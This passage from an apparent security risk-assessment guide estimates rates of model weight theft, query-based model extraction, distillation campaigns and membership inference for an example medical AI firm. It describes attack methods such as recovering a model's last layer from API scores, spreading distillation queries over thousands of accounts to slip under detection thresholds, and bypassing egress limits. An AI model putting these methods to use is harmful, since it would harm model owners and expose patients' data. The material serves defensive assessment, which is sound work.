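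Other parts of the definition raise the result. The scores describe the most capable actor in each grade attacking an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker never gets them. The 41% also doesn't account for the chance that the company notices and stops the copying. These errors may not cancel out, and an assessor cannot tell which is larger.

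Treating the 38 vectors as independent alternatives is worse. Even if every score stood for the lowest probability in its band, an amateur would have about a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one vector. That is far too high as an estimate of the chance that an amateur steals the weights. The vectors aren't independent, since a company that updates its software slowly is probably careless about passwords too. Success with a vector may also only bring an attacker closer to the weights, which is much easier than stealing them. The table is more useful for finding routes that an assessment has missed and for seeing which routes become feasible as attackers get better.

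### How long a copy takes

The last share in the firm's calculation depends partly on how long the file takes to transfer. The file is 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits, so the transfer takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second and about 31 hours at ten megabits per second.

| What the thief copies | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 1 GB | 8 seconds | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
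| Compressed weights, 35 GB | 5 minutes | 47 minutes | 8 hours |
| Full weights, 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3 hours | 31 hours |
| Larger model, 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 19 days |

RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. The example firm benefits less because its model is much smaller, and a company that stores only an adapter gets almost no benefit.

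The firm multiplies two estimates to get its last share. It guesses that a quarter of the intruders who reach the weights would want them, since others would be looking for patient records or keys to resell. Its storage can currently send data at a gigabit per second, so copying the weights would take 19 minutes, and the firm doubts that it would notice and stop an intruder in that time more than one time in five. The share is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

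If the firm limited outbound traffic from the storage to ten megabits per second, its customers wouldn't notice, because that is still enough for about 250 letters of five kilobytes every second. Copying the file would then take 31 hours. If the firm could stop four out of five thieves in that time, the share would fall to 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the annual rate of theft to 0.005. A thief who compressed the file first would need only eight hours. If the firm stopped half of those thieves in time, the rate would be 0.0125.

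These figures depend on somebody responding to an alert. A transfer that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and takes 31 hours ends at 1 a.m. on Sunday, so a firm whose security staff work only on weekdays would gain very little from the limit. An intruder with administrator's rights might also switch off the limit, which is a good reason for RAND to ask for hardware-enforced limits at SL4. The intruder might instead copy the file to another account with the same cloud host, which would carry it over the host's own network and bypass the firm's limit.

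### Llama, Fireworks AI and the evidence on rates

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's Llama, leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in January 2024. Meta had been giving Llama's weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online for anyone to download.

The firm's calculation for intruders wouldn't have predicted the Llama leak, because people outside Meta already held the file legitimately. The insider calculation fits better, and it gives 1.5 expected leaks a year with 3,000 authorized holders instead of 12 and the same invented chances for each person. The leak is therefore a warning to companies that distribute their weights widely, but it provides little evidence about thefts from a company that keeps them on its own servers.

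The two intrusions at Fireworks AI in October 2026 are more relevant. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first intrusion, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, intruders used its internal credentials to reach a number of customer accounts. The second began on October 23 with an incident at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. In the bulletin that Greig quotes, Fireworks says the intruder used the provider to reach those machines the next day and ran "an unauthorized workload". A person familiar with the matter said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

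Fireworks' account of the damage changed as it investigated. 杨亮 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that in its first notice, on October 9, the company confirmed only that intruders had accessed secrets such as keys, and said it had found no sign that account or model data had leaked. On November 9, it announced that the same early October breach had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Its assessment of the second breach's effect on one customer, the software company Notion, also changed. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), Fireworks believed on November 2 that only synthetic test data was involved, warned four days later that real customer records might have leaked, and confirmed the list on November 8.

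An assessor who logged the first breach on October 10 would have wrongly recorded that no weights were exposed. Fireworks had not necessarily been careless, because a company that has only begun to look can accurately report that it has found no sign of a leak. The assessor should record the date of each statement and check again a few months later. 杨亮 notes that the investigation was still going on in November and might find further effects.

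Fireworks calls the models incomplete, so whoever has them may not be able to use them as finished products, but any private data the models memorized could still be at risk. Descriptions differ on whether intruders accessed the data or stole it. The assessor can safely count the first breach as weight exposure, but should count it as weight theft only if the company confirms that copies left its systems.

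In the second breach, Fireworks noticed the suspicious activity the same day, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, but customer data had already been affected. Same-day detection may be far too late for a file that takes 19 minutes to copy.

None of this gives the firm a reliable rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of the 2,000 customers that kept their own models at Fireworks had incomplete models exposed. The rate for those customers would be 1% in 2026. If nine other hosts of the same size had no such incident, the rate across all ten would be 0.1%. The 20 exposures wouldn't be independent, because they would all come from one break-in. An intrusion at a host also doesn't always reach customers' weights. When Hugging Face first disclosed its July intrusion, it reported access to internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. The assessor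 would therefore count that case as an intrusion but not as an exposure of weights.

The Fireworks case raises doubt about the firm's guess that a quarter of intruders who reached its weights would copy them. The attackers, according to 杨亮, wanted access tokens to resell, but they also reached incomplete weights and pieces of datasets. Intruders who come for something else may take a model if they find one. If half would copy the weights, the annual rate of theft would be 0.04, double the firm's best guess but still within its range.

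## Model extraction through queries

An attacker can use queries to recover some of a model's actual weights, calculating them from the numbers an API returns. A company can often prevent this by changing what its API returns. An attacker can also copy the model's behaviour, which works on any model whose answers the attacker can read. The copy's weights may be nothing like the original's, but a customer might not notice the difference.

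### Recovering parameters

The simplest model to recover is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a hospital uses one to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, based on the number of earlier admissions (x₁) and long-term conditions (x₂):

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The API returns the probability p, so the attacker can calculate the left-hand side. Each query gives one linear equation in three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b. For an imaginary patient with no earlier admissions or conditions, the API returns 11.9%, which makes the left-hand side −2, so b is −2. One admission and no conditions gives 18.2% and a left-hand side of −1.5, so w₁ is 0.5. No admissions and one condition gives 26.9% and a left-hand side of −1, so w₂ is 1. The attacker has now recovered the whole model with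 three queries. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted models through queries in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). On Amazon's machine-learning service, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to recover a logistic regression that recognized handwritten digits. They also found that returning only the predicted category, without probabilities, makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it.

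A large language model has billions of unknowns and many nonlinear layers, so nobody can solve it this way. The last layer, however, is linear. Before choosing the next token, the model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. The last layer multiplies that list by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary to produce a score for each token.

If the hidden width is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens, every list of five scores is a mixture of the same two lists in different proportions. An attacker who sends ten prompts can put the ten lists of scores side by side in a matrix, but only two columns will be independent. The attacker keeps adding prompts until the number of independent columns, called the matrix's rank, stops growing. That final rank is normally the hidden width. Rounding in the scores makes every column look slightly independent,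 so in practice the attacker measures how much each extra dimension contributes and looks for a sharp drop.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The APIs they attacked returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token they chose. By raising the scores of a few tokens at a time, the researchers reconstructed the full list of scores. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation, and found their hidden widths, 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Among other defences, the researchers proposed stopping customers from adjusting scores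 and seeing probabilities in the same request.

The example firm would lose little to this attack. If its model has a hidden width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (both figures are invented), the last layer holds about 1 billion of the 70 billion parameters, or 1.5%. The width is already public because the firm started from an open-weight model. The firm's API returns only the text of a letter. The firm records this in its inventory and will reassess if an engineer adds probabilities to the output.

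### Distillation campaigns

Distillation originally meant training one model to match another's full list of probabilities. Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs don't expose enough information for that. So attackers train on the text of the answers instead.

The most detailed account by a victim is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

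| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, step by step, which is useful for training a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

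Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Outsiders can't check this from the totals it published. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it argues for export controls on advanced chips in the same post. That month OpenAI also wrote to members of a House committee that it had evidence DeepSeek was still trying to distil US models, according to Defense One (2026).

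The White House responded on April 23 with memorandum NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum describes industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks, but it names no companies. Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full abilities of US models, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. On April 22, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorize sanctions against organizations responsible for such extraction, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

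In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), their joint advisory, the agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

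The advisory contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. This doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but an assessor shouldn't rely on the advisory for exact dates.

China rejected the accusations the next day. The Foreign Ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms, KLKN-TV's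 *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports. The ministry had taken a similar position over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that everyone does it.

Some evidence supports the claim that companies commonly distill each other's models. Asked in testimony whether xAI had distilled other companies' models, Elon Musk answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. The same article argues that the main problem in the Chinese cases is how the companies got access and worked around the API's intended use, more than the distillation itself. For an assessor, how common distillation is matters more than who is to blame, because if it is common,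 a competitor anywhere might try it.

### How much the copies gain

The number of exchanges measures how hard somebody tried to copy a model, not how much their own model improved. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. He and his colleagues used 20 billion tokens in one such stage for their model Olmo 3. But he says that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and that making it work is a research problem in itself.

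In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. It mostly gives a model its first examples of a new skill, and developers then have to do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and learns from scores on its own attempts. Another model's answers cannot replace that practice. The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that researchers had already objected to the lack of evidence.

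*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that the effect has been oversold, though it calls data from frontier models a fantastic starting point for reasoning. Its author doesn't think Chinese developers would suffer greatly if they had to stop distilling. The agencies argue the opposite, citing the scale of the campaigns. But scale is weak evidence of benefit, since a company might collect millions of answers simply because they are cheap.

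Controlled experiments give a better idea of the gain, though on a much smaller scale. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. It compared the result with the original model and with a copy trained only on questions and correct final answers.

| Test | Untrained | Questions and answers only | Worked solutions from a commercial model |
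|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.76% | 3.43% | 51.75 to 54.78% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.01% | 11.25% | 12.09 to 16.33% |

The worked solutions added about 50 percentage points on the easier test but only 1 to 5 on the harder one. The untrained model scored below 1% on school mathematics, which suggests that its errors weren't only mathematical, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The gain depends heavily on the task, so an assessor can't apply a figure from one kind of work to another.

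### What a campaign costs the attacker

The attacker's bill for queries is easy to estimate:

cost = exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account produced 2,000 output tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at $15 per million. Both the token count and the price are uncertain, especially the token count. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

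| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $480,000 |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $2.4 million |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $6 million |

The two higher figures may be too high if his estimate includes the prompts, because providers usually charge less for input than for output. The attackers may also have paid less than the list price. The agencies say companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

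Even at $6 million, the answers cost far less than the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. But that comparison understates the cost of extraction, because the attacker still needs a capable model to train, the computing power to train it and people who can make the data useful. Chinese developers have much less computing power than their US rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined.

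The price of the answers is better compared with the cost of getting similar ones another way. At a hypothetical $20 each, a million worked answers from experts would cost a developer $20 million. An API would supply a million answers of 2,000 tokens each for $30,000. The developer would still need good prompts, which Lambert says are often the hardest part to obtain.

The same reasoning applies to the example firm. If it charged $1 a letter and a competitor needed 50,000 letters (both figures are invented), the letters would cost $50,000, compared with the $4 million the firm spent on fine-tuning. The competitor would also need 50,000 sets of clinical notes to send. A company that already has that many real notes could probably train its own model on them, so the most likely attacker is one that lacks data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly argues that independent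 Chinese developers distil because they are short of good data, while those inside large technology companies have their own. The September advisory weakens this explanation because it also accuses Alibaba, which is a large technology company.

### Testing with copies of one's own

A company can measure how exposed it is by trying to copy its own model. It trains several test copies, each on a larger number of the model's answers than the last, and measures how good they become. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, set out how to do this properly, based on 47 papers about attacks on image classifiers. They recommend reporting two measures:

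accuracy = test cases the copy gets right ÷ all test cases

agreement = test cases where the copy and the original give the same answer ÷ all test cases

The second measure, called fidelity, is how often a model agrees with the original, and it can differ considerably from accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right on 90 of 100 test cases. A perfect copy repeats its ten mistakes, so it has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. An independently built model might also be right on 90 cases but make ten different mistakes, which gives it 90% accuracy but only 80% fidelity.

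The firm can't take a success rate from the literature because published attacks assume very different attackers. Some have the original training data, some have related data and some have none. Attacks without real data often need millions of queries, while those with real images typically use no more than 50,000. Oliynyk and colleagues consider two attacks comparable only if they assume the same knowledge, and their largest group of comparable attacks contained less than a quarter of the papers. They also distinguish the number of queries an attack needs from the query budget, which is how many the attacker can afford to send or can send before somebody stops them. The test measures the number needed, and the firm's prices and controls influence the budget.

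The test should start its copies from a model that an attacker could realistically use. In *DistillGuard* (2026), for instance, an already capable open model with 7 billion parameters learns from one with 14 billion. The example firm's competitor could download the same 70-billion-parameter base model that the firm used, so the test copies start from that. The firm sends its model invented notes from outside its fine-tuning data, then trains copies on 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 of the resulting letters. Any letters used to tune the copies count towards the total. The firm repeats each run with different random starting conditions to see which differences are noise.

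Two correct discharge letters rarely match word for word, so the firm compares their facts, such as diagnoses, drugs and follow-up appointments. To measure accuracy, doctors judge whether they would send each letter. They have to check the facts because a copied model may learn to sound right before it gets the facts right. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Gudibande and others in which open models learned ChatGPT's style but remained much less factually accurate.

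The firm also needs a comparison copy built without its model, so it fine-tunes the same base model on letters from a general commercial model whose supplier permits this. The results below are invented. Doctors would send 90% of the letters the firm's own model writes.

| Test copy | Agreement on facts | Letters doctors would send |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no queries | 60% | 55% |
| 1,000 queries | 70% | 66% |
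| 5,000 queries | 80% | 76% |
| 20,000 queries | 86% | 83% |
| 50,000 queries | 87% | 84% |
| Built without the firm's model | 72% | 78% |

The copy's accuracy rises steeply at first and flattens after about 20,000 queries, so a competitor would gain little by collecting more. With 50,000 queries, the copy is 29 percentage points more accurate than the untrained base model, but extraction adds only six of those points because a competitor could gain the other 23 without using the firm's model. With 5,000 queries, the copy is slightly worse than the one built without the firm's model, so the firm would benefit greatly from stopping a competitor at that point.

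These figures describe one method of copying, and a more skilled attacker might make a better copy with fewer queries. A competitor might also want to copy only part of what the model does, such as writing letters for heart patients. Oliynyk and colleagues report that copying some of an image classifier's categories gave better results than copying all of them with the same number of queries. The firm should therefore repeat the test for its most valuable specialties.

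### Why detection thresholds miss campaigns

Extraction spread over many accounts evades the simplest detection method, which is to investigate any account that exceeds a set limit. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. The resellers also replaced any account that Anthropic banned.

More sophisticated detectors examine the content of queries as well as their number. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes PRADA, which monitors the distribution of consecutive queries and raises an alarm when it differs from normal use, and D-ADD, which looks for unusual distributions in each account. Oliynyk and colleagues note that monitoring can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. But an attacker who divides the queries among hundreds of accounts leaves little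 evidence in each one, and mixing in ordinary customers' requests hides the pattern further.

Providers therefore have to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic noticed that some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers combine their records, because one campaign may use all of them. Their indicators include round-the-clock use without normal pauses and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. But Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought conversation logs from legitimate accounts. These buyers send no queries, so the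 provider has no unusual traffic to detect.

The example firm can guard against extraction more easily than a provider that lets anyone sign up online, because it signs a contract with each hospital. Suppose a typical hospital requests 100 letters a day and the firm investigates any account that requests more than 1,000. A competitor with one account could request 900 a day and collect 20,000 in just over three weeks. With ten accounts requesting 200 each, it would need only ten days, and each account would look like a slightly larger hospital. But it would be difficult to get ten accounts when each requires a hospital contract. The firm could also compare each hospital's requests with the number of patients it discharges, which would expose a small clinic that requests 900 letters a day.

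### What false alarms cost

Lowering the detection threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent customers. Suppose a large provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. If its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, it flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when attackers are rare.

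The harm from each mistake depends on what the provider does next. A request for identification may take an honest customer a few minutes, while a suspension may stop their business. The agencies advise companies to alter answers subtly for suspected distillers. Companies can also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security, though the advisory says that safety researchers and outside evaluators should know when a model changes. If they don't know about the change, attackers may train on poor data, but honest customers may also rely on poor answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that this conflict between protection and usefulness is hardest to resolve where accuracy is critical.

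The example firm should never secretly degrade its letters, because a false alarm could then put a wrong drug dose in a real patient's letter. When an alarm goes off, it can phone the hospital instead. If 1% of its 300 hospitals trigger a false alarm each month, staff make three calls, which is manageable. At 20%, they would have to make 60 and would probably start ignoring the alarms.

### The example firm's extraction rate

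The 2026 campaigns don't provide an attack rate for a company like the example firm, because they targeted some of the most capable general models in the world and involved several developers attacking at once. Nobody has published a similar count for specialized medical software. The firm therefore has to base its estimate on the number of companies with a reason to copy its model. It counts only sustained attempts, in which a competitor collects letters for weeks to train a model, and excludes cases such as a customer trying a hundred strange prompts.

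The firm identifies five competitors that lack enough clinical notes of their own, and gives each a 2% chance of making a sustained attempt in a year. That is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 attempts a year, or one every ten years. An attempt succeeds if the competitor collects enough letters to build a better product than it could have built without them, and wins some of the firm's hospitals as a result. The test suggests that 20,000 letters would be enough to improve the competitor's model, and the current threshold might not stop anyone from collecting them. But the improvement would be modest, and hospitals don't change suppliers quickly. The firm puts the chance of success at 0.5:

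annual rate of extraction = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

This is one successful extraction every 20 years on average, two and a half times the firm's estimated rate of weight theft. All the inputs are invented, and in a real company the number of attempts would be the least certain, because a competitor that copied the model successfully would have good reason to hide it. If the firm has misjudged the number of attempts by a factor of three in either direction, the rate could range from about 0.017 to 0.15 a year. More test copies would not narrow that range much, because they can improve only the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed.

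## Inference attacks on training data and user prompts

In an inference attack, the attacker wants information about the people whose records were used to train a model or who send it prompts, whereas a competitor who extracts a model wants a product to sell. Membership inference is the most general form of leakage from training data, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), while training-data extraction is a stronger attack because it recovers the record itself.

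Revealing that someone's data was used in training can be harmful by itself. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that someone has the disease. Membership would reveal much more about the example firm's patients if the firm fine-tuned a separate model on notes from HIV clinics.

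### The likelihood-ratio test

Models usually fit the records they trained on better than new ones. The simplest attack measures how well the model fits a record and classifies it as training data if the fit is good enough. But some records are easy for any model to fit. A note that reads "routine recovery, discharged home" would score well even if the model had not trained on it, while a note about a rare disease might score badly even if it had.

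The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, solves this by judging each record against its own expected scores. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out for classifiers. The attacker trains many models similar to the target, called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without it. Each shadow model gives a probability p for the record's correct category. The attacker converts p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), because the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve, and fits one curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the rest. Finally, the attacker gets the target model's score for the record and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

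likelihood ratio = height of the "trained with it" curve ÷ height of the "trained without it" curve

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores average 3 when the record is in the training data and 1 when it isn't, and that both sets of scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's score is 3.2, the ratio is e^(−0.2²/2) ÷ e^(−2.2²/2) = e^2.4, so that score is about 11 times as likely if the record was in the training data. The probability of membership also depends on how common members are. If one candidate in 100 is a member, the score raises the odds of membership from 1:99 to 11:99, which is a probability of 10%.

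A language model doesn't sort a record into one correct category, so attackers use the probability it assigns to each token in the record. They can get these probabilities only from an API that returns them or from the model's weights, so stealing the weights would make the attack easier.

LiRA requires a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their experiments, which was practical because some of their image classifiers took only six minutes to train. They also tested a version that needs less compute. It trains shadow models only on data that excludes the target record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing a target. At a low rate of false alarms, this version found at most 20% fewer members.

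### Why averages mislead

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. Many studies instead reported accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members.

Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is equally likely to be right about anyone. Only the first is a serious threat, so accuracy alone doesn't show how dangerous an attack is. Against the example firm's data, the first attack would expose 400 of the 400,000 patients.

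The same problem appeared in a real attack. The simplest attack was 60% accurate on an image classifier, but of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognizing non-members, which is of little use to someone trying to expose a patient.

They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The table compares the simplest attack with LiRA on two image datasets and one text dataset.

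| Training data | Simplest attack: accuracy | Simplest attack: true positives at 0.1% false positives | LiRA: accuracy | LiRA: true positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 78.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | 50.0% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On the images, LiRA is only four or five percentage points more accurate than the simplest attack, but it identifies thousands of training-set members with high confidence, compared with almost none for the simplest attack.

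Another common measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC is also an average, and more than half of it can come from false-positive rates above 50%, which no attacker would accept.

### The base rate

As with the detector for distillers, even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when members are rare. Suppose an attacker screens 1 million people, 10,000 of whom are in the training data, using an attack with a 10% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags 1,000 members and 990 of the 990,000 others, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is about 50%.

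| Members among 1 million candidates | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 900 | 92% |

The attack is the same in every row, so an assessor needs to know who the attacker would screen. An insurer that used a weak attack to screen a whole city would get mostly false alarms. A relative who already thinks a particular person was a patient starts from a much higher probability, and the same result could make that relative almost certain.

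Jebreel and colleagues retested LiRA with members making up no more than 10% of the candidates. They also had the attacker set the threshold using only shadow models, since using the target's training records would require already knowing which records were members. Precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower. The attack also flagged very different records when they repeated the training with different random choices, although its ranking of records by risk was more stable. An assessor who uses a single run to identify vulnerable records may therefore pick the wrong ones.

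Their results are mildly encouraging for the example firm. Standard measures against overfitting weakened the attack, and starting from a pre-trained model, as the firm did, weakened it further while making the model more accurate. But they tested image classifiers and a model of shopping records, so the benefit may differ for a language model trained on clinical notes. They also suggest dividing the model's average error on new records by its average error on training records, as a quick warning sign that doesn't require an attack. The further this ratio rises above 1, the more the model's behavior on training records differs from its behavior on new ones, and the better LiRA tends to work.

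### What strong attacks achieve on language models

Several studies reported successful membership inference on large language models, with AUCs of about 0.8, but they used flawed test data. The benchmark WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after January 1, 2023 as non-members, so an attack could do well by detecting mentions of recent events. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Das and others, in which a simple classifier used only the words in each article, not the language model. It identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far outperforming the best attack proposed on that benchmark.

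*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* found in 2024 that the attacks often barely beat guessing when researchers removed such differences. Wang and colleagues made the comparison fair by testing models partway through training. Because the developer had shuffled the training data, the text a model had already seen differed only by chance from the text still to come. They tried six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

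These weak attacks trained no shadow models, so their failure doesn't show that language models are safe. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Larger models weren't consistently more vulnerable. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion.

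Repetition made more difference. The AUC rose from 0.620 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model once on a full dataset to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half of the data. Developers usually train a large model only once on most of its original training data, but a company may train it several times on a small fine-tuning set. The example firm should therefore expect its clinical notes to be more exposed than these results for ordinary training suggest.

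In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single document more directly. They repeated an official 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They could then compare their model with the released one, which had gone through the same stage without those documents.

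For documents inserted once, the comparison identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. No real attacker would have such an exact comparison model, though one trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well. Without a comparison model, no attack identified more than 1.6%. If 0.2% of candidates were members, fewer than one in 100 flagged documents would be members, even using the exact comparison model with the original score.

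As in the earlier study, repetition greatly increased the risk. These figures are for scientific papers and are approximate, because each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs.

| Times the model saw the paper | Members identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

Results also varied by type of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the comparison identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers, even though the model had seen each document once. They conclude that the attack works on short, formulaic texts if the attacker has a close comparison model and similar non-members. Many clinical notes are short and formulaic, so the firm shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

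It is much easier to tell whether a model trained on a whole collection. With the exact comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that it had. A hospital that suspected the firm of using its notes without permission might therefore be able to show this, even if no single patient could. The hospital would need similar notes that it knew the firm had not used, because training on many scientific papers also improved the model's scores on papers it had never seen, by nearly twice as much as including a particular paper did. Without the comparison notes, the hospital could mistake a model trained on similar notes for one trained on its own.

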